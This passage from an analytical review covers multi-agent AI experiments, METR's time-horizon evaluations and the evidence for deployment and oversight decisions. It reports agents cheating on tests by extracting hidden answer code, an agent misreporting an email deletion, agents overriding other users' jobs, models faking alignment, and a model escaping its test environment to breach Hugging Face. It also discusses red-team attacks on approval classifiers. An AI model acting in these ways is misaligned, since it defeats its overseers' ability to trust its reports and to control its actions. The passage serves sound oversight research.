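People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents could have written themselves lists of steps to work through at each heartbeat, but they rarely or never did so without explicit instructions. They usually asked for detailed directions instead, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. The timers were unreliable for part of the study, which may partly explain this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing them.

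The clearest apparent exception began when a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep answering each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. However, the researcher had started the conversation with a question about agent coordination, so the agents didn't come up with the subject themselves.

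Shapira and colleagues place these agents at level 2 of a six-level scale by Reuth Mirsky, one of the paper's co-authors. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person, rather than just getting stuck and waiting. The researchers argue that their agents couldn't do this, because the agents took irreversible actions and started background processes with no end point, apparently without recognising the risk. Yet the agents could also install software and rewrite their own instructions, which the researchers consider level 4 actions. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "over-trust" for this mismatch between what agents can do and what they are competent to do.

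The cases support this as a warning about what such agents may do, but they're weaker evidence for the level itself. A level describes what an agent reliably does, and the study didn't estimate how often failures occurred. Some behaviour also looks like level 3. After discussing a suspicious request, one of the Claude agents told the other that they needed their owner's guidance on how cautious to be. An agent that asks for guidance only sometimes might still belong at level 2, but deciding that requires counting how often it asked when it should have.

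### One agent for each user

An agent may serve its own user competently and still leave a group of users worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several simulated users wanted a share of something limited. In one, a single coordinating agent served everyone. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

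| Environment | What users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Merge queue | Time to test code before a release | Value of code merged, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
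| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About half as often as with the coordinator | – |

Anthropic simulated consultancies and software teams, and found that groups of agents working toward a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. In the scenarios Paliskara and colleagues designed, by contrast, the users' requests competed, and the coordinator could see every request and had nobody to persuade.

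The API key results partly reflect how much initiative the agents took. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in four-agent teams took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. The scenarios differed by team size, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a team leader with no work of its own improved results at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. The agents may therefore have been able to act but lacked someone to set priorities.

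In the same environment, agents differed in how far they deferred to other users' claims. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. A language model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well even when its agents override some users.

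Other failures came from the software. In the personal assistant environment, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs. But the message was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47–67% of them, so in the rest the agent did not choose to ignore the request. When failed Opus 5 runs were retried, the agent honoured the request 45.5% of the time. Making the agent read its messages before checkout raised this to 73.1%.

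More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another did better than those that could (81.0% versus 69.5% in the runs available for comparison). Both groups could read shared patient notes.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Among these experiments, long-running simulations give agents the most room for initiative. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools and a system for proposing and voting on laws. They ran five versions of the town with the same roles, rules and starting conditions but different models. The table combines their results with Yetman's (2026) crime counts for the single-model worlds, from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*.

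| Model | Crimes | Survivors out of ten | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within four days | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | None |
| All four | 237 | 3 | More votes than any other world |

The rules prohibited violence, but the experimenters gave agents the tools for it and a prompt that encouraged it. The prompt listed punching and intimidating other agents among the ways to restore "Influence", one of the needs that agents had to maintain, and then said that violence was criminal. It also told one agent, a conflict mediator named Anchor, to "manufacture productive conflict", and suggested physical confrontation as one method.

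All five worlds had the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why the outcomes differed so much. The models may have resolved the conflicting instructions differently, or the differences may be due to chance. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, but they report figures from only one run per world.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt a smaller version of the town and ran it many times with a newer Grok model. Five runs under identical rules produced between 2 and 123 crimes. In one of their studies, the agent Anchor committed 90% of all crimes. In the original mixed world, where Anchor ran on Gemini, it committed 3 of the 237. The combination of role and model seems to matter more than either alone.

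The deaths may have had little to do with crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the original logs and concluded that agents had died by running out of energy, sometimes while they still had credits to buy more. The collapse in the Grok world may therefore show that its agents lacked self-sufficiency. An agent that runs out of energy when it could recharge has also failed to recognise a very basic limit.

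Akkil and colleagues also claim that agents' behaviour depends on the other agents around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world, but in 0.4% in the mixed one. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04%. There were ten Grok agents in their own world and three in the mixed one, and those three didn't include the conflict mediator. Claude's increase consists of three offences, all by an agent whose role was to take risks that others avoided. The idea is plausible, but testing it requires several runs in which agents with the same roles have different neighbours.

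Some of the best examples of initiative were harmless. In the mixed world, a Claude agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of other agents' behaviour, with predictions to check later, and built a monument to agents that had died. Lovely chose these projects itself, but its prompt had made projects of this kind likely by describing scientific discovery as the town's "richest calling" and making Lovely responsible for preserving the town's history. The experiment gave little chance to observe deference to humans, because no owner lived in the town or read the agents' final replies.

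### From simulated users to real ones

Some of these behaviours also occur outside experiments. Anthropic based the conflict experiment on something it had seen in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents using techniques that other agents had shared on a message board during an actual attack. Microsoft tested a live internal platform with over 100 agents and concluded that one agent's reliability doesn't predict how a network of agents will behave.

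The frequencies are much less likely to carry over. Mythos 5's 98% truce rate depends on who its opponents are and whether a person is available, and the personal assistant results depend on when the software delivers messages. Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. When a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* pretended to be an agent's owner, the agent replied that this might be a social engineering test and that it wouldn't fall for it.

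De Marzo and colleagues found strong conformity among agents in the laboratory, whereas agents on the public platform Moltbook rarely made their own posts more similar to the ones they had commented on. The two results are compatible, because the laboratory agents saw everyone's choice and had to answer immediately, while a Moltbook agent may never see most of the site and can write about something else. But a high majority force measured in the laboratory is a poor basis for predicting that agents on an open platform will come to agree.

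Experiments with simulated users also leave out much of human oversight. In the API key environment, each user explained the jobs in an opening message and then said nothing. Baumann and colleagues found that real users of coding agents often object to finished work. If another agent stopped a real user's job, that user might complain and get it restarted, so experiments with silent users could overstate the harm from poor coordination.

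That depends on people noticing the problem, and they may not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents spent a week trading real goods on behalf of 69 employees and completed 186 deals. Employees with stronger models got better outcomes, and those with weaker ones didn't notice their disadvantage.

People may also change their behaviour in response to agents, which a scripted user can't do. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of agents in groups with real people. This changed which conventions the groups adopted, how strongly they agreed and how much they felt the result was theirs, but the effects didn't simply grow with the number of agents. According to the paper, studying one person with one agent would not have predicted this.

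A direct test would repeat one of the simulated tasks with real people. The group orders in *Worse Together* would work well because the stakes are low and each person knows what they wanted. Some participants could watch and correct their agents, while others would see only the finished order. Comparing both groups with the original simulation would show how much of the failure people catch when they can watch it happen.

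## Whether interaction data should count in capability evaluation

People may want to use results from Anthropic's flaw-finding agents and the simulated towns as evidence of what the models can do. To measure this in a capability evaluation, evaluators give a model good tools, clear instructions and enough time, so that if it fails, the likely reason is its own limits. Most interaction data come from agents in very different conditions. A Moltbook agent, for example, may run on a cheap model with default files, and its owner may never ask it for anything difficult.

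### How the time horizon works

The best-known capability measure for agents is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, and for some it relies on estimates. When a new model comes out, METR's staff first adjust the surrounding software on a small practice set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, and check whether it cheated or ran out of tokens. Finally they fit a logistic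 curve to the results, which can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here P(t) is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and β is 1, the model finishes half of five-hour tasks, 20% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of 75-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 75 minutes.

An agent with a five-hour horizon has an average success rate of about 50% on tasks that take people five hours. METR explicitly rejects reading the horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone, and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,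 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand agents could do one each. This rule matters for groups of agents because they can produce a great deal of work without doing any task that is long in METR's sense.

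### The latest estimates

METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model was close to the top of the test, which had few very long tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

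Cheating made the next estimate even less certain. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

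*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, presents new results and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

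The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

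Increasing the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

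### Five hours and 42 minutes

In its usage study, Anthropic cited Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours alongside the length of turns in Claude Code, where the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. It concluded that "the latitude granted to models in practice lags behind what they can handle", and called the gap a deployment overhang. But it also said that the two figures are not directly comparable, and added in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them.

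The footnote is right, because five hours is how long a person would need for the task, while 42 minutes is how long the software ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The longest turns could therefore already include tasks at the limit of what the model can do, leaving no gap.

The two figures are also different kinds of statistic. The horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. Few people would delegate work at that failure rate, so the 80% horizon, which is shorter, would be a fairer comparison. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than 42 minutes, and the length of a turn depends on what the user asks for. A request to rename one function will produce a short turn however capable the model is. Many users also spread one large task over dozens of turns. METR's tests, by contrast, have no users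 to interrupt the agent or answer its questions.

The weaker claim that ordinary use doesn't reveal a model's limits still holds. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it would be very surprising if most turns ended because the model could do no more. Anthropic's records of its own staff are better evidence of an overhang than the comparison with METR, because interventions fell while success on the hardest tasks rose. Researchers could test for an overhang directly by taking similar requests, randomly letting the agent finish some of them without approvals or questions, and having people grade all the results without knowing which were unsupervised. If the unsupervised work were as good, that would mean users had been giving the model less freedom than it could handle.

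Other data from real use suggest instead that benchmarks overestimate what agents can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for matched models. Naam puts OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to score them, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

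If Naam is right, people who give agents little latitude on messy work may be judging them correctly. But the comparison uses extrapolations, which could be wrong even if METR's direct measurements are sound. Success in real use also depends on what people ask for. Researchers who bring an agent their hardest problems or write vague requests will record a short horizon.

The 12-minute figure can be consistent with another statement from OpenAI. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an agent, success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.3, a system with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would still finish 20-hour tasks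 about half the time. Whether it "can" do those tasks depends on whether the word means doing them sometimes or doing them reliably.

### What interaction data could add

METR's standard procedure tests one agent per run, so it can't measure what agents accomplish together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in a July 2026 evaluation together reached results they probably could not have reached alone. An evaluator who looked only at single-agent scores would underestimate what a system of many agents can do.

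Records of behaviour also contain things that no evaluator thought to request. When Szeider gave agents no task, o3 devised and debugged an ant-colony algorithm, which few people would have put in a test. Such behaviour is mainly evidence of what a model tends to do. But a model that does something unprompted must also be able to do it, so evaluators can use these records to find abilities they haven't tested.

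The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is a stronger argument for reading records, because the score was hard to interpret without them. The same runs produced a score of either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and reviewers can find cheating only by examining what the agent did. Capability evaluation already counts this kind of interaction data, the log of an agent's interactions with its tools and test environment.

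Tests also go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Real use has no fixed top score, since people bring harder work as models improve, but this makes success rates hard to compare over time. If agents succeed on 70% of requests in both January and June, they may have become much better while the requests got harder, or they may not have improved at all.

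### Why a striking record can mislead

Outsiders can't see owners' prompts on Moltbook, so a detailed legal argument posted there may be evidence that an agent can write one, or only that it can post a draft its owner pasted in.

Posts also become well known because they're remarkable. De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.19 million posts from Moltbook. If agents had a one-in-100,000 chance of writing something brilliant by luck each time they posted, about 42 of those posts would be brilliant. A reader who saw only those would greatly overestimate the agents' abilities. METR avoids this by choosing the tasks beforehand and counting every run except those it has to repeat because something broke.

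When many agents contribute to a result, it is hard to say whose ability it demonstrates. One agent may have had the idea, another may have written the code, and a person may have told them which of two attempts to keep. Even a result that clearly belongs to the group may come only from its larger budget, since a hundred attempts by separate agents are also more likely to produce a success than a single attempt.

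An agent's failure to do something in interaction data is even weaker evidence about its capabilities than its success. Most comments on early Moltbook got no reply, but the agents may still have been able to hold a conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, two OpenClaw agents kept one going for days when a researcher told them to. In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to remove obstacles such as missing instructions or memory before they count a failure. Some models may also hold back deliberately, which researchers couldn't detect from silence on a public site.

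Companies' internal data have these problems too. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and judged that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

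Evaluators can keep much of the realism of everyday use by taking tasks from it and running them under controlled conditions. Hong (2026) did this at the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. Epoch knew what it had asked for and what good work looked like, so these failures are better evidence about capability than a Moltbook account that posts little.

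### What a record would need

The evidence required depends on the claim. To show that a system can do something at least once, a researcher needs a clear description of the task, a check on the result and a full transcript. The check can't be the agent's own report, which may be wrong. Ash, an agent in *Agents of Chaos*, reported deleting an email that was still on the server. The transcript has to include the prompts, the files the agent loaded and any messages from people, because the result might reflect the owner's ability rather than the agent's.

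A claim about reliability requires data from every comparable attempt, including failures. To credit a result to the group, researchers must compare it with the results of agents that had the same model, tools, instructions and total budget but couldn't communicate. To claim that a system can't do something, they must show that it had the means and a reason to try, and preferably that several people tried hard to get it to succeed.

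Each of these claims has to specify the system it is about. Lassiter and Bent warn that people use the word "agent" for programs that call a tool, programs that pursue a long objective and programs that adapt over time, so evaluators may compare very different things under one name. A model with a memory file and a search tool may succeed at a task that the same model fails without them.

The table applies these requirements to two cases. The first is Crustafarianism, the lobster religion that agents founded on Moltbook. The second is Anthropic's search for security flaws, in which a group of 45 agents found 266 flaws and agents working separately found 21.

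| Requirement | Crustafarianism | Search for security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Clear task | None; people called it a religion afterwards | Yes: find new flaws in 15 projects |
| Check on the result | Anyone can read the posts, but nobody defined success | A separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new |
| Prompts and human messages | Unknown | The researchers wrote the prompts and had the logs |
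| All attempts | Public posts only | Totals for both arrangements |
| Model and budget | Unknown | Claude Mythos Preview; 27 million tokens for the group, 6.5 million for the separate agents |
| Comparison without communication | None | Yes, but with a smaller budget and assigned search areas |

Crustafarianism meets almost none of the requirements. The posts show that accounts on Moltbook produced religious texts about lobsters, but any recent chatbot can write such texts on request, so the posts aren't informative about capability. The interesting claim is that agents invented and spread a religion without being told to. Supporting that claim would require the first agents' owners to release their prompts, configuration files and transcripts. Researchers could then run many agents with the same files and see how often they founded a religion. Even a good result would mostly show what agents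 are inclined to do rather than what they are able to do.

The search for flaws supports the claim that Mythos Preview agents, given a virtual machine each, a shared forum and 27 million tokens, can find many security flaws in open-source software. The main doubt is about the judge's verdicts, because the judge was also an AI agent. The claim would be stronger if human experts checked a sample of those verdicts.

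The experiment doesn't show that the agents could do together what none could do alone, because the two arrangements differed in budget and search areas. Finding the 266 flaws isn't a long task by METR's definition either, because agents can look for separate flaws in parallel. A better test of group capability would use one problem that can't be split up, such as a flaw that only appears when several parts of a program interact, and would give a single agent the same total budget as the group.

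## Whether interaction data should guide deployment decisions

After learning what an agent can do, someone still has to decide whether to release it, how much it may do without asking, and when to restrict it again. Interaction data are relevant to each of these decisions in a different way.

### Release, latitude and withdrawal

An unreleased agent has no records of ordinary use, so the decision to release it has to rest mostly on controlled tests and experience with earlier models. A limited release can supply some of the missing records. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. It began as a research preview on one subscription plan. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported several months of tests and announced that new sessions on its individual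 and Team plans would start in auto mode.

Usage data are more directly relevant to latitude, because a company can compare what happens when the same agent has to ask permission more or less often. The right amount of latitude may depend on the kind of action. Auto mode, for example, never lets the agent send secrets outside the user's environment, however well the session has gone.

Taking autonomy back from an agent requires fast information about that agent. Claude Code uses a simple rule based on interaction data: it returns to manual approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Moltbook had no such rule and reset every agent's key at once after its breach. The company must also still control the model. It can switch off a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so releasing a downloadable model calls for more evidence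 beforehand.

### The case for watching agents in use

Tests before release usually leave out the user and much of the product, so Anthropic argues that they can't determine how autonomous an agent will be in practice. The company therefore wants developers to invest in monitoring after release. It also opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in.

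The first part of this seems right, though a test before release can still show that a model is too dangerous under any settings. The second part is in Anthropic's commercial interest. The company sells agents that are more useful when they run for longer, and it reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also holds the data, which outsiders can't check.

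Its February evidence was that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which it took as a sign of active monitoring. The reasons for interrupting support this only modestly. Apart from supplying context or corrections, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves (14%), or to change the requirements (5%). Preventing harm isn't among the listed reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it, and the list leaves out about a third of interruptions. These data show that people redirect agents, but not that people who watch an agent catch its dangerous actions.

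The August announcement contains much better evidence against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

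The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also points out that real users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of requests were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests people may pay more attention when an agent asks rarely and about something that matters.

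I think the August experiment also weakens the February argument. People who miss a dangerous command when the software stops and asks them about it may well miss one that scrolls past while they watch. The result supports adding an automatic check but gives little reason to rely on human monitoring.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the classifier's blocks cause sessions to be flagged, the auto mode group will contain more sessions where nothing bad happened, which would lower its rate. The rate among all sessions would be more informative, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups could still differ in other ways.

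Research from outside Anthropic supports part of the company's view. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. Agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates for AI agents. Each certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, on their five-level scale from user as operator to user as observer. It would apply only to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

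The developer would give the certificate issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would get the certificate. Otherwise, the issuer would ask for a new version of the agent or the case. A new tool or environment would require renewal, though minor changes could go through faster.

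The difficult part of certification is showing that an agent operates no higher than its certified level. Suppose a developer wants a level 3 certificate, which is for agents that consult their users about preferences and direction. A few dozen tests in which the agent does so don't show that it always will, so the issuer has to look for situations in which it goes ahead alone. Logs from real use could help the issuer measure how often a certified agent skipped a consultation it should have made. Feng and colleagues don't make such logs a condition of renewal, but the scheme would be stronger if they did.

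Certificates could also help developers avoid poor combinations of agents. Each agent would carry its certificate in its metadata, where other agents and their developers could read it before working with that agent. For example, a group of only level 1 agents would wait for somebody to assign tasks, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or debug it.

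An agent's user can be another agent, so a level 4 agent could get approval for consequential actions from a second agent without any person knowing. A certificate would have to specify who may approve such actions. It would also have to be hard to forge or transfer, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes agent identifiers as neither standardised nor mature.

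OpenClaw agents would be especially hard to certify, because their prompts, their memory files and the agents around them on Moltbook can all change at any time. Under a literal reading of the renewal rule, most OpenClaw agents would have to renew their certification constantly. The scheme fits a commercial product with fixed settings much better.

### Limits that don't depend on the data

Some researchers think no record of good behaviour should justify full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They reviewed agent products and research, and sorted the possible benefits and harms under 14 values. For some values, such as efficiency, both benefits and risks grow with autonomy. For safety, security and privacy, they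 found mainly growing risks.

Their argument about security explains where they draw the line. As long as developers decide what code an agent can use, they can block dangerous functions beforehand, but they can't foresee every function an agent might write for itself. A clean record is limited in the same way, since it covers only what the agent has done so far.

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments against full autonomy, ranging from existential risk to job losses, and reject any time limit on their position because they think some of the arguments will always apply. Two of the arguments bear directly on interaction data. Models have pretended to share their developers' aims while pursuing others, and their written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced them. If an agent behaves well because it expects someone to be watching, months of logs showing good behavior are weak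 evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't expect that.

These positions are supported more by argument than by empirical evidence. Mitchell and colleagues' review classifies possible harms but contains no accident rates for agents with more and less autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues cite OECD figures in which reported AI incidents rose from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023. Those figures are based on press reports about all kinds of AI, and many more people started using AI during that period.

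One reply is that human control doesn't always help. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) points out that the idea of keeping humans in the loop assumes people make better decisions than AI, which isn't always true. Feng and colleagues accept that full autonomy might be justified where the information is too complex for users to follow, or where the agent runs in a closed simulation.

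Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They had independent evidence and a very strong reason to check it, whereas a programmer facing a fiftieth permission request may have neither. Adewumi and colleagues' argument has a similar problem. They conclude that humans must oversee AI because people accept its decisions uncritically, but people who do that will be poor overseers.

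Others object that human involvement slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues answer that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That is a real harm, but it isn't a safety argument, and it probably wouldn't persuade someone waiting for a medical treatment.

The limit is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. Their written definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a sandbox could be acceptable, depending on what counts as a constraint. Adewumi and colleagues require "responsible human oversight" and leave developers and other stakeholders to work out its form for each use. To do that well, they would need evidence about which kinds of oversight work.

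The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A fixed rule can require that someone always be able to stop an agent, whatever its record, while usage data can help decide how often the agent should ask for approval.

### Whom people blame

Giving an agent more freedom may also change whom people hold responsible when it causes harm. After their experiment with stories about an AI hacking bank accounts, Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people in the UK and US and swapped the roles of human and AI. The table compares the new ratings with the original ones, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

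| Story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

When one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more responsible in either role. When the hacker had chosen the method, they rated the hacker as more responsible, whether human or AI, but they gave a human hacker 93 and an AI hacker 80. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI as less autonomous than humans and therefore less responsible for the same act.

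A further study, again with about 160 people, added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped its security tests. The developer's causal rating was about 82 and the AI's about 73. The user's fell below 40, from 51 in the original story, even though leaving the AI unsupervised was an extra reason to blame them. In the other version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found the danger in testing but released the AI anyway to beat competitors. The developer's rating was about 78. Participants evidently didn't excuse a developer for not knowing about a danger, so a company couldn't count on avoiding blame by not collecting data.

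However, these ratings depend on how the AI is described. When the researchers described it as a language model directing a separate tool, the rating for a user who had asked only for money dropped from 51 to 25, though the user's actions were the same. The ratings are also opinions about fictional cases, not legal judgements, and they don't show who could have prevented the harm.

None of the stories included a user who approved each action. I expect people would blame such a user more. If so, and if real users behave like Anthropic's testers, mandatory approval could shift blame onto users without making agents much safer.

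### What monitoring misses

A monitor may need to read an agent's messages and files to find out why it did something harmful. These can contain private information about the agent's owner and about people who never agreed to be monitored. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, report that the times and details in an incident report may be enough to identify a user. Companies may also be legally unable to share logs that contain personal data.

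Anthropic protected privacy partly by publishing only groups of actions that involved enough calls and customers. This also removed anything that only a few customers did, which could include the most dangerous uses.

Anthropic also sees only the traffic to its own models. If a Claude agent negotiates with an agent running on another company's model, each company can see what its own agent did and the messages it received, but not what led the other agent to act as it did. Agents on Moltbook run on many models, so no single provider could have reconstructed what happened there.

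Rare catastrophes are hard to rule out, even for a monitor who sees every action. Suppose someone checks a million independent actions and finds no catastrophe. If each action has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which is 5% when *p* is about three in a million. The record therefore can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service handling 100 million actions a day would average about 300 catastrophes.

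Real actions aren't independent, because agents that share a model or read the same message can fail together. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models in auto mode succeeded. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If runs of the same scenario usually have the same outcome, the result is closer to 72 independent trials, which can't rule out a success rate of around 4% on similar attacks.

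In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an internal testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Averages from customers' use could hardly have predicted this, since it happened in a test and involved a model that no customer had. The incident proves that such a breach can happen, though a single case is a poor guide to how often. Klonick (2026) warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

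For this reason, usage data seem a good basis for decisions about common, reversible mistakes but a poor one for decisions about rare catastrophes. Testing a system with deliberate attacks provides more information about those. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, the classifier initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Finding the same weaknesses in ordinary logs might have taken a long time.

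### What current rules require

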